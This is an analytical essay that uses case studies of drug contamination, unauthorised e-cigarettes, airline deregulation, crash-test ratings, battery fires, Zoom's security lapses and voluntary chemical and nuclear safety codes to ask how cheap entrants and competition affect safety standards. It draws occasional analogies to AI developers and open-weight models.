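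Testing failed for heparin, a blood thinner that manufacturers extract mainly from pig intestines, much as it had for the milk. The standard test measured how well a sample slowed clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that this test relied on the assumption that any contaminant would weaken the sample. In 2007 and 2008, an altered form of chondroitin sulfate, a substance that resembles heparin, passed the test and caused severe reactions in patients. Chemists needed much more sophisticated methods to identify it.

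Estimates of deaths from contaminated heparin vary widely. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, while *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* gives more than 100 deaths in North America alone. *Heparin Mimetics* gives 246 deaths among patients receiving heparin during the period, but the contaminant may not have caused them all. Many patients who need heparin are already very ill, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

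Hospitals were unlikely to notice the contamination early. Millions of American patients probably received contaminated heparin (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014, *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*), but doctors reported only hundreds of reactions.

Fraud by suppliers is again the best explanation for the contaminated heparin. Chemical analysis in *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* indicates that someone deliberately added the contaminants in the first steps of preparation. Disease among Chinese pigs had made the raw material scarce, so the shortage may have motivated the fraud more than competition from a cheap rival did. Baxter, an established American company, sold much of the contaminated heparin in the United States. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the active ingredient,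 because it had confused the plant with another one.

Ranbaxy, once one of India's largest drug companies, was a low-cost entrant to the American market. A whistleblower, Dinesh Thakur, exposed its poor practices (Counterview, 2025). In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to charges that included selling adulterated drugs, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in fines and settlements. By 2018 the company no longer existed. Customers could not have detected the problem by looking at a pill. The case shows that an entrant can break a rule that applies to every company, but it provides no evidence that brand-name companies lowered their own standards to compete.

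*Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compared generic drugs made in India with equivalent ones made in the United States, using a sample of 2,443 drugs. The Indian-made drugs had 54% more serious adverse events, which include hospitalisation, disability and death. Co-author George Ball (2025) told a US Senate committee that researchers had not been able to study the question properly before because they could not tell where a drug came from.

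Older drugs accounted for the worse results for generics made in India, according to Indiana University. In IBJ's *Study co-authored by IU researcher finds generic drugs made in India have*, co-author John Gray says that old drugs keep getting cheaper and that the pressure to cut costs may lead to production problems. The age pattern is some evidence for this view, because newer drugs should show a similar gap if Indian factories were simply worse. However, the study compares places of manufacture, not prices, and older drugs may differ in other ways. Gray also stresses that India has good manufacturers and the United States has bad ones.

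Another explanation is weak inspection. The FDA arranges overseas inspections in advance, and Technology Networks' *Generic drugs produced in India linked to more severe adverse events* reports the concern that this gives manufacturers time to hide problems. In Deccan Herald's *Indian generic drugs meet global standards, quality not region dependent*, an alliance of 23 leading Indian companies replies that approval standards are the same in India and the US and that Indian plants face far more scrutiny. But the same approval standard does not guarantee equally careful production ten years later. Low prices and weak inspection probably work together, since a manufacturer under pressure to economise is more able to do so when inspection is weak.

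Generic production has been moving from advanced to emerging economies, so a composition effect could be large. If the whole 54% reflects worse quality and India's share of a drug's production rises from a quarter to a half, with the rest made in America, adverse events would rise about 12%, from 1.135 to 1.27 times the American level. Ball recommends telling consumers each drug's origin and quality. Disclosure suits this lemons problem well because the patient bears the risk.

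### Disposable e-cigarettes in the United States

The American e-cigarette market is a closer parallel to AI because the entrants are cheap, mostly Chinese, and often ignore a standard that incumbents had at least tried to meet. The standard also protects people who are not customers. To get FDA authorisation, a company must show that its product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency weighs the benefit to smokers who switch against the risk that other people, especially teenagers, will start using nicotine.

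The standard restricts some features that buyers can see and many want, such as fruit and candy flavours, which appeal to teenagers and to plenty of adults. In 2019 Juul, then the leading brand, dropped the mango, mint and creme flavours that had produced most of its sales (Perrone, *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology*, 2026). The following year the FDA prioritised enforcement against flavoured cartridges, the kind Juul had sold. It then observed a tenfold increase in high-school students' use of flavoured disposables, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). This was a composition effect, as users had moved to the product that the agency was watching less closely.

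NAQC, a network of stop-smoking helplines, reports that disposables grew from 25.9% of e-cigarette units sold in February 2020 to 57.7% in March 2026. Schoute, Kittle and colleagues used shop scanner data to estimate how much e-cigarette spending went to authorised products (*Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*, 2026).

| Product | Share of all spending | Authorised share of that spending |
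| --- | --- | --- |
| Tobacco flavour | 20.8% | 93.1% |
| Menthol flavour | 38.6% | 26.1% |
| All other flavours | 38.8% | 0% |
| Refill cartridges | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Disposables | 41.7% | 2.4% |

In total, 69.4% of spending went to unauthorised products, and the true figure may be higher because the data exclude vape shops and online sellers. This is not the entrants' market share, however, because some of the money spent on unauthorised refills probably went to an incumbent. Those refills made up 28.4% of all spending, or about two-fifths of the unauthorised total. In 2023 the FDA refused to authorise menthol and mixed-berry pods for the Vuse Alto, made by R.J. Reynolds, part of British American Tobacco (BAT). Vaping360's *FDA Authorizes Vuse Alto, Popular Tobacco Industry Vape* reports that Reynolds kept selling the menthol pods while it challenged the decision in court.

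The law covers all e-cigarette sellers, but enforcement has been limited. GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026) reports that more than 6,000 products were on sale, of which the FDA had authorised 39. The Justice Department had taken 88 civil and criminal actions since fiscal year 2022, according to *Most E-Cigarettes Sold in the U.S. Are Illegal*.

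Enforcement can still reduce a particular brand's sales. After the FDA acted against Esco Bars in 2023, the brand's weekly sales fell to an estimated 68.5% below what they would have been without the action. Esco Bars and Elf Bar both dropped out of the ten best-selling disposables in 2024, but other brands replaced them, according to a Reuters report reproduced by CalPSC, a Californian environmental group. By April 2026, more unauthorised vapes were appearing with "Made in America" labels. NACS (2026), the convenience-store association, relays the suggestion that this may be a way to avoid the crackdown on imports.

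The incumbents first defended the FDA's authorisation rule and then began to depart from it. In 2023 Reynolds, a BAT subsidiary, complained to the FDA that unauthorised vapes were illegal and damaging legitimate businesses. By 2025, BAT's American vape sales had fallen by 33 million units, or about 10%, from their 2022 level. Reuters' *Battling unregulated vapes, Big Tobacco tries a new strategy* (2025) revealed that Reynolds planned to launch its own unauthorised disposable vape, Vuse One, in three states. "Not having access to this world weighs on our company's bottom line," its spokesman said. Altria, which makes Marlboro cigarettes in the United States, had also stopped treating unauthorised vapes as illegal.

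This is a practice effect, and the company linked it to lost sales. Reynolds proposed to skip the review but still differ from its rivals in other ways. It said that its products had undergone due diligence, that large national retailers would sell them, and that its marketing would follow stricter policies. The FDA (2025) warned Reynolds about the plan in September, and the company postponed the launch the next month, according to Business Day's *BAT delays US vape launch amid FDA focus on unlicensed products* (2025). Among other incumbents, Rumney found that Philip Morris International preferred to stay within the rules, while Altria still planned a test launch of an unauthorised nicotine pouch.

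In May 2026 the FDA authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes and, on 8 May, announced that it would generally not prioritise enforcement against certain products with pending applications. To qualify, a product's application must have passed an initial check for completeness, but the FDA need not have judged whether the product is good for public health. The products remain illegal without authorisation (National Law Review, *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance*, 2026), but that offers little protection if the law is not enforced. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups sued in July, calling the policy an unlawful safe harbour. In August an appeals court overturned FDA denials covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products (Anderson, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*, 2026).

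By October a Reynolds subsidiary was promoting fruit-flavoured Vuse pods with colourful, scented mailers. Critics compared the mailers to the "scratch and sniff" advertisements for flavoured cigarettes that the company agreed 20 years ago to suspend (Lim, 2026, *Vape critics accuse RJ Reynolds of marketing to kids*). Juul won authorisation in August for a new device with an optional age check, initially in tobacco and menthol flavours.

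Cheap imports only partly explain the incumbents' change. The FDA was supposed to decide on applications within 180 days, but Vuse One's had been pending since 2022. A faster decision would have left Reynolds with less of an excuse. Reynolds had also sought permission for berry-flavoured pods before 2023, so it wanted to sell flavours regardless of Chinese competition. Pressure from imports was also easing by the time the flavoured pods arrived. 中财网's *英美烟草口含烟美国暴增220% 烟草产业链迎布局良机* (2026), a Chinese market report, says that Vuse's American revenue rose 20% in the first half of 2026 and attributes the rise to tighter enforcement.

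Political influence may also have mattered. In a Senate Finance Committee letter (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, accused Reynolds of buying the May policy with a $5 million donation to a pro-Trump political group eight days earlier. The timing is suggestive but does not prove a bargain. AP's *FDA move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches into U.S. blindsides officials* (2026) reports that senior staff in the agency's tobacco centre had not expected the policy, which makes a purely scientific explanation harder to believe.

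The composition effect can move a larger share of users to less protected products while fewer people come to harm. Perrone reports that teenagers who still vape mostly use unauthorised Chinese disposables, but that teenage vaping has declined overall. Similarly, total AI misuse could fall while the remaining misuse moved to open-weight models.

Reynolds has meanwhile been trying to tighten the rules for its competitors and loosen them for itself. In January 2026 it filed the complaint that led the USITC (2026), the American trade commission, to investigate imports of disposable e-cigarettes. Its vaping subsidiary has also sought to join a lawsuit against the FDA's authorisation rule. According to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, the companies complain that slow reviews hold back their products while illegal Chinese ones flood the market. An AI developer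 could likewise ask for limits on Chinese models and less testing of its own models, citing Chinese competition as the reason for both.

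## Industries where safety held or recovered

Weak standards improved in air travel, cars, battery-powered devices and video calling, though sometimes only after people had died. Flying in the United States kept getting safer after Congress opened the airline market to discount carriers in 1978. Cheap Chinese cars went from some of the worst crash results in Europe to top ratings. Hoverboards and e-bikes set homes on fire before the authorities acted. Zoom fixed much of its security within months of its flaws becoming widely known.

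### American airlines after 1978

Airline deregulation ended government control of fares and routes but left the safety rules in place. A new airline still needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before its first flight, whereas some e-cigarette sellers entered the market without the approval they needed.

The research review *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) found that accident rates stayed close to their earlier downward trend after US airlines were deregulated in 1978. The risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999), with data up to 1996, found that deaths per passenger mile kept falling until a run of bad crashes in the mid-1990s, but accidents per departure had levelled off around 1980. Savage attributes the levelling off to a lack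 of new safety technology and thinks it would be hard to justify blaming deregulation.

The new airlines had a worse record of fatal crashes. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, calculated that a passenger's risk of death per flight was twelve times as high on the entrants as on the established trunk airlines. By Rose's account of their figures, the risk was 1 in 870,000 on the entrants and 1 in 11.8 million on established carriers. Together with the overall risk of 1 in 7.4 million, these figures imply the entrants' share of flights, *s*. In deaths per million flights,

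s = (0.135 − 0.085) / (1.15 − 0.085) = 0.047.

The entrants flew only about 5% of the flights but raised the average risk to about 60% above that of the established carriers. This composition effect occurred while flying as a whole was becoming safer. The estimate rests on very few events, because only three of the 19 entrants had a fatal accident, one each.

Studies that counted all accidents found less evidence against the entrants. Kanafani and Keeler compared 25 entrants with 20 established airlines over 1982–85 and could not show that the entrants were less safe. They also found weak evidence that the entrants spent relatively more on maintenance. Rose found that airlines with more operating experience had fewer fatal accidents, but that experience made little difference to total accidents, which could reconcile the results. The entrants were probably more dangerous at first, but nobody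 could have measured by how much.

Later data are consistent with this. *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, compared airlines in their first five years with older ones over 1990–94. New airlines flying large aircraft had 11.5 incidents (such as engine malfunctions and small fires) per 100,000 departures, compared with 5.1 for established airlines. The new airlines' rate more than tripled between their first and second years. FAA officials suggested that fleets might be growing faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft.

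There is little sign that the older airlines neglected maintenance after deregulation. Their accidents per departure fell by 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, and those that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%. In a study of 42 jet engines, Kennet found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

Financial pressure did seem to affect safety at some airlines. Rose found that an operating margin five percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest for small and mid-sized carriers and may not have existed for the largest, which regulators perhaps watched more closely. Savage notes that three-quarters of the data came from before deregulation, when profitable airlines may simply have bought safer jets sooner. But Rose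 found a similar pattern in incidents during the 1980s, and pilots at loss-making airlines complained more about maintenance. This is the best evidence from aviation for a practice effect, and it concerns weak firms more than market leaders.

### The ValuJet crash

In the two and a half years after October 1993, ValuJet grew from two aircraft to more than 50. According to FlightGlobal, it flew only old DC-9s, paid some of the industry's lowest wages and used 11 outside firms for heavy maintenance. The FAA began a special review of the airline in February 1996, after four safety incidents in two months.

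On 11 May, a fire in the cargo hold brought down Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32*, a case study of the accident, traces the fire to oxygen generators, canisters that supply the cabin's emergency masks and become very hot when they operate. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed about 144 expired generators from two ValuJet aircraft. It had no safety caps for them, and its contract set a penalty of $2,500 for each day of delay. Mechanics signed off the work as if the caps had been fitted. A clerk who did not know what the canisters were then listed them as empty and sent them back to ValuJet, which carried them as cargo on Flight 592.

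Cheap, fast growth and outsourced work contributed to the crash, but the cargo hold met the rules. It had no smoke detector because designers had expected any fire there to run out of oxygen. A chemical fire on an American Airlines jet in 1988 had already shown the weakness of this assumption. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, then recommended detectors and extinguishers, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) initially refused because of the cost, according to the NTSB's *Airplane Cargo Compartment Fires*. In February 1998, prompted by the entrant's crash, the FAA required both in existing passenger aircraft by early 2001, so the incumbents had to raise their standard too.

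The FAA also changed how it treated new airlines. It grounded ValuJet and, when it returned the airline's licence in August, limited it at first to nine aircraft and four cities, the Los Angeles Times reported. Flight International described a plan to scrutinise new carriers more closely for five years, control their growth and limit contracted maintenance. The GAO had found that inspectors visited large new airlines about three times as often as established ones, but showed no clear tendency to focus on those with the most problems. Ten years after the crash, a consultant told AviationPros that nearly all low-fare airlines had new aircraft and their own maintenance departments.

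Passengers alone would have provided a weaker incentive for safety, because even a crash put them off only briefly. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three people booking in the next two weeks avoided that type of aircraft, but within eight weeks bookings had returned to within 10% of their old level.

Airline deregulation probably saved lives overall. Savage estimated that it caused nine to twelve extra aviation deaths a year, with only 1.3 from new jet airlines and most of the rest from small commuter planes that replaced jets. But cheaper tickets led people to fly instead of drive, which saved 200 to 300 lives a year. A cheap entrant's effect on total harm therefore depends on what its customers would otherwise have used.

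### Cheap cars and published crash tests

Few car buyers can judge how a body shell will behave in a collision. In 2005 the German motoring club ADAC drove the Landwind, a Chinese SUV that cost €15,000, into a barrier at 64 km/h. The frame collapsed, and the result was the worst in a frontal test in ADAC's history. Engineers had to cut off part of the dummy's legs to get it out, according to Mail & Guardian's *Chinese SUV’s ‘catastrophic’ crash-test results* (2005).

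The Landwind had already been on sale in Europe for three months. China Daily (2005) reported that its importer complained that ADAC had given no warning of the test, while the manufacturer asked another German body, TÜV, to check the car against European safety standards. A second Chinese car, the Brilliance BS6, received one star out of five in 2007. DW's *Chinese Car Crumples* (2007) reported that the result had eased German carmakers' fear of an influx of Chinese cars. Incumbents could keep their own standard and use the published score to help sell their cars.

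Landwind returned in 2010 with a new model that earned two stars from Euro NCAP (2010), Europe's independent crash-test programme. Another Chinese brand, Qoros, earned five stars in 2013. By September 2026, three of the four new cars in a round of tougher tests were Chinese, and all three earned five stars. The other car, from the European brand CUPRA, earned four stars with standard equipment and five with an optional safety pack. Euro NCAP (2026) put Chinese models at 7% of new car sales in the EU in 2025 and cautioned that there was "still some way to go".

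The programme can also make a manufacturer repair a particular fault. In July 2025, Euro NCAP (2025) reported that a side airbag in Chery's Tiggo 7 had failed to protect a child's head. Chery's first repair did not work, and the car dropped to four stars. By October the company had redesigned the system, and Euro NCAP restored the fifth star. In the same round, Dongfeng's cheap electric Box received only three stars after welds in its body failed, though other affordable electric models had earned four or five.

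The star rating also measures how well a car protects pedestrians and cyclists, so a buyer who wants five stars for the family's sake pays for some protection of strangers as well. A combined rating for AI models could work similarly if customers cared about it, because a developer would need good scores both for protecting customers' data and for refusing dangerous requests.

In India, cars from established makers failed crash tests along with the cheap entrant's. In 2014 the Tata Nano, famous as the world's cheapest car, received zero stars for adult protection, as did the Suzuki-Maruti Alto 800, Ford Figo, Hyundai i10 and Volkswagen Polo. Global NCAP's *Crash Tests Show India's Cars Are Unsafe* notes that the five models made up about a fifth of new car sales. Global NCAP tested the entry-level versions, none of which had airbags as standard. Ford and Volkswagen knew how to build safer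 cars, so the low standard reflected what the Indian market and law then accepted.

The published scores and the law both pushed carmakers to build safer cars. Crash rules took effect for new models in October 2017 and for all models made in India in October 2019, according to the Ministry of Heavy Industries (2023). The legal frontal test runs at 56 km/h. The rating test runs at 64 km/h, which involves about 31% more energy (the square of 64/56). The law therefore removed the worst cars, while the star ratings gave companies a reason to exceed the legal minimum. Tata improved its Nexon after the car received four stars in 2018, and that December it became the first car made and sold in India to win five, as Global NCAP describes.

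The effect of the ratings is hard to separate from that of the rules, because manufacturers knew the rules were coming. The five-star Nexon went well beyond the rules, which suggests that the ratings had an effect of their own. David Ward, the head of Global NCAP, told Autocar Professional that the zero-star results had increased demand for safer cars, but he was not a neutral judge because his organization issued the ratings.

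Carmakers' standards can still vary from country to country. In 2026 Chery's Tiggo 7 Pro got two stars in South Africa, where side head protection was not standard. Global NCAP accused Chery of publicising ratings that did not apply to the cars on sale there, including a European five-star result. The Automobile Association notes that the tested car was from the previous generation, which makes the comparison with the European result a little unfair. But Toyota, a long-established brand, did no better that year, with zero stars for its outgoing Starlet and two for its Corolla Cross. A good score in a demanding market is weak evidence about what a company sells elsewhere. Similarly, the safety of an AI developer's own filtered service is weak evidence about the safety of the same model offered as a download.

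### Hoverboards and e-bikes

Hoverboards, self-balancing electric scooters, were a popular Christmas present in 2015. Many came from little-known Chinese factories, and some had lithium-ion batteries that overheated and caught fire. Buyers could not inspect the cells, but news outlets soon reported the fires. Amazon and other retailers withdrew many models that December.

Early in 2016 UL, an American testing company, wrote a standard for the electrical systems of hoverboards. The standard was voluntary, but in February the US Consumer Product Safety Commission warned companies that it would regard boards that did not meet the standard as defective. In July ten companies recalled about 501,000 boards after at least 99 reports of batteries overheating, smoking or burning. The recall did not include the brand of hoverboard that investigators blamed for a fire that killed two girls in Harrisburg,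 Pennsylvania, in March 2017.

The commission could easily find retailers and importers, and they could stop sales faster than it could trace factories abroad. Cloud companies that host open-weight AI models could apply similar pressure, but only to customers who do not run the models on their own machines.

E-bikes were harder to deal with because many people needed them for work. New York's food couriers often bought cheap bikes and replacement batteries, then charged them in apartment buildings, where a battery fire could also kill neighbours. In March 2023 the city passed a law that banned selling, leasing or renting out e-bikes, scooters and their batteries unless they met UL standards. The ban took effect on 16 September and applied to every seller.

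| Year | Fires | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 104 | 4 |
| 2022 | 220 | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 18 |
| 2024 | 277 | 6 |

In the first full year under the law, deaths fell by two-thirds but fires rose by 3%. The fall in deaths is encouraging, but much of it could be due to chance, since a single fire below a block of flats had killed four people in June 2023. The number of fires is a better measure of battery safety, and it had at least stopped doubling. The law applies to new sales, so it cannot quickly remove the batteries already in people's homes. Public warnings and safer places to charge may also have saved lives.

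An AI law that applied only to new models would leave a similar stock of old ones in use, and unlike batteries, downloaded weights don't wear out.

### Zoom in 2020

Zoom competed with older video services such as Cisco's Webex by being easy to use and offering free meetings. It had about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and more than 200 million in March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices and schools. Zoom was convenient partly because its meetings were weakly protected. Strangers could guess or find a meeting's number and break in, sometimes to shout abuse at schoolchildren.

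Zoom had also advertised end-to-end encryption, which means that only the participants can decode a conversation, but the company held keys that could unlock its customers' meetings. Security researchers and journalists could detect this even though ordinary users couldn't, and Zoom's sudden fame gave them a reason to look. A researcher had already revealed in July 2019 that Zoom had installed hidden software on Macs that bypassed a browser safeguard, but the disclosure did little to slow the company's growth.

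On 1 April 2020 Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced that its engineers would stop work on new features for 90 days and concentrate on security and privacy. Within days Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many users. New York City's schools banned the service in April and readmitted it in May. Zoom did not introduce genuine end-to-end encryption until October. The freeze resembles the pause that some AI developers once promised in their safety policies, but Zoom kept serving its customers throughout. It was also gaining users very quickly, so it could delay features more easily than a company losing users.

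In November the US Federal Trade Commission settled a complaint that Zoom had misled users about its encryption since at least 2016. Zoom had to run a security programme and submit to outside assessments every two years, but it paid no fine. Two of the five commissioners dissented, saying the settlement did too little for the affected users. The law against deceptive claims had covered Zoom and its rivals all along, but it would not have required any of them to promise strong encryption.

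Incumbents responded by advertising their security as better than Zoom's. Google barred Zoom's desktop program from its employees' computers, made its own Meet service free and promoted Meet's security. Incumbents could compete this way because customers had begun to care about security risks.

Protecting customers and protecting everyone else can conflict. Zoom first planned to reserve end-to-end encryption for paying users, partly so it could help the police with abuse on free accounts. After protests, it offered the encryption to everyone. An AI company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to store conversations to look for misuse, since customers may see that as a loss of privacy.

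### How much harm came first

The speed of repair varied from months to more than a decade.

| Hazard | First clear warning | Main repair | Known harm before the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fires in airliner cargo holds | 1988 | Detectors and extinguishers due by early 2001 | 110 deaths on Flight 592 |
| Chinese cars in Europe | 2005 | First five-star model in 2013 | No count, but few were sold |
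| Small cars in India | 2014 | Crash rules for all models in October 2019 | No count |
| Hoverboards | Late 2015 | Recall in July 2016 | At least 99 reported battery failures |
| New York e-bikes | 2021 | Sales law in September 2023 | Up to 28 deaths |
| Zoom | July 2019 | Encryption in October 2020 | Disrupted meetings and loss of privacy |

Zoom acted quickly because it could change its product from its own servers and send updates to users. The developer of a closed AI model can do the same. Airlines had to refit aircraft one at a time, but the FAA took most of those 13 years to order any refitting.

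An industry can learn from accidents when failures are visible, happen more than once and leave it able to correct itself. Aviation also learns from events that kill nobody. In 1990–94, scheduled American airlines had 201 accidents, of which 45 were fatal, and 2,879 less serious incidents. With about 14 incidents for every accident, a regulator can spot a careless airline before one of its planes crashes. Recalls and stricter rules for new entrants also rely on records of past failures.

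Many AI failures fit this pattern, such as leaked customer data or faulty code, but helping an attacker engineer a pathogen does not. The first visible failure could kill more people than all the accidents described here, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used. For this risk, it would be indefensible to wait, as the FAA did, for enough cases to justify the expense.

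Crash tests can reveal a weak body shell before anyone dies in the car. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities before release serves the same purpose, but it is harder to get right because people who misuse models look for new ways to cause harm. Records of blocked requests could serve as AI's equivalent of aviation's incident reports, but the maker of an open-weight model has no such records for downloaded copies.

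## Voluntary safety codes in chemicals and nuclear power

Governments forced many of the repairs to aircraft, cars and batteries, but AI companies' safety policies consist mostly of voluntary promises. The American chemical and nuclear power industries have decades of experience with such promises. Chemical companies wrote a safety code after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. It helped the industry's reputation, but researchers have found little sign that it made plants cleaner. Nuclear utilities set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and it still inspects plants more closely than the government does.

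### Responsible Care

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The public blamed other chemical companies too, as most people did not distinguish one company from another. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

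The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could satisfy one code's requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association did not require outside checks, and at the time of the study it had never expelled a member for not meeting the codes.

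King, who later ran the survey of Christensen's 77 cases, and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. To add up different chemicals, they weighted each one by its toxicity:

E = Σ w_c e_c,

where *e_c* is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that a plant emits and *w_c* is 1 divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's total with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

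Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the programme, as were large firms and those with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that the programme slowed members' improvement is therefore weak, but there is no evidence in the data that it sped it up.

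Members also sped up their emissions reductions less than non-members did. After 1990, members' yearly reductions were about 2 percentage points larger than before the programme, while non-members' were about 11 points larger. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have diverted public pressure from members to non-members. Members may also have had fewer easy reductions left to make.

The promise survived competition. The number of participating firms rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, although more than 1,300 other firms sold chemicals without making the promise. But it was so loose that a member could cut its spending on pollution control to match a rival's price and still comply.

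A record of expelling members may discourage polluters from joining to hide their poor performance. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier firms and another cleaner firms. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had expelled members who did not comply. Lenox tentatively suggests that the expulsions explain the difference, but four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations.

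### A better reputation and perhaps fewer accidents

Responsible Care protected companies from the consequences of each other's accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. They measured how far each firm's share price departed from the level expected from wider market movements in the five days after another firm's accident.

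Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. The loss shrank because accidents at members' plants did less damage to other firms' share prices, but non-members benefited as much as members did. Barnett and King think that plant tours and open communication reassured the public, though they did not measure either.

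This success may have weakened the programme's main source of discipline. A company has a financial reason to press a careless competitor to improve if the competitor's next accident will lower the company's own share price. Once public relations work prevents most of that loss, the company has much less reason to apply that pressure.

Members may have become less prone to accidents, which would justify some of the reassurance. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) analysed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 members' plants, a 69% reduction. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

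The estimated 69% reduction in accidents is probably too high. The raw figures in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show more accidents at members' plants (1.59 per 100 plants a year) than at others (1.12). The 69% comes from adjusting for the kinds of firm that joined, and is significant only at the 10% level. It implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the non-members' rate. Instead matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 29%.

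Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why a code might reduce accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents lowers a company's liability and insurance costs, and managers can do a lot to prevent them by being more attentive. Reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment and may bring the company no profit. A voluntary code thus seems to work better against harm when the company would bear part of the cost.

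### Outside auditors

By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013). Membership was therefore a weaker signal about a company than before. The association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

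The third-party audits seem to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

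A likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, while the programme still set no limit on emissions. A company could be certified for good procedures even if its emissions target was undemanding. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an audit of whether it followed its own safety framework even if the framework was weak.

### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. In *Hostages of each other*, Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and described safety practices before the accident as appalling. The title echoes INPO's founding chairman, who said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". An accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against them all.

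According to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry. Its teams, which include experienced plant operators, visit each plant and compare its work with the industry's best practice. INPO does not publish the scores it gives plants, but chief executives hear one another's scores in private, so a poor score embarrasses an executive in front of the people best able to judge it.

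A poor safety record can also cost money. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. The nuclear blogger Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that the federal Price-Anderson Act in effect makes plant owners insure one another against accidents. On this account, owners have a direct financial stake in each other's safety as well as a shared reputation.

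The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "gorilla in the closet". The NRC also relies on INPO, especially for training programmes. Its chair told Camacho that INPO's reviews were far more intrusive than the NRC's own.

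INPO's effect on safety is harder to measure than Responsible Care's. According to INPO, every company licensed to run a commercial American reactor has remained a member, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Camacho cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysis that credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, which means many of the measures INPO asks for pay for themselves.

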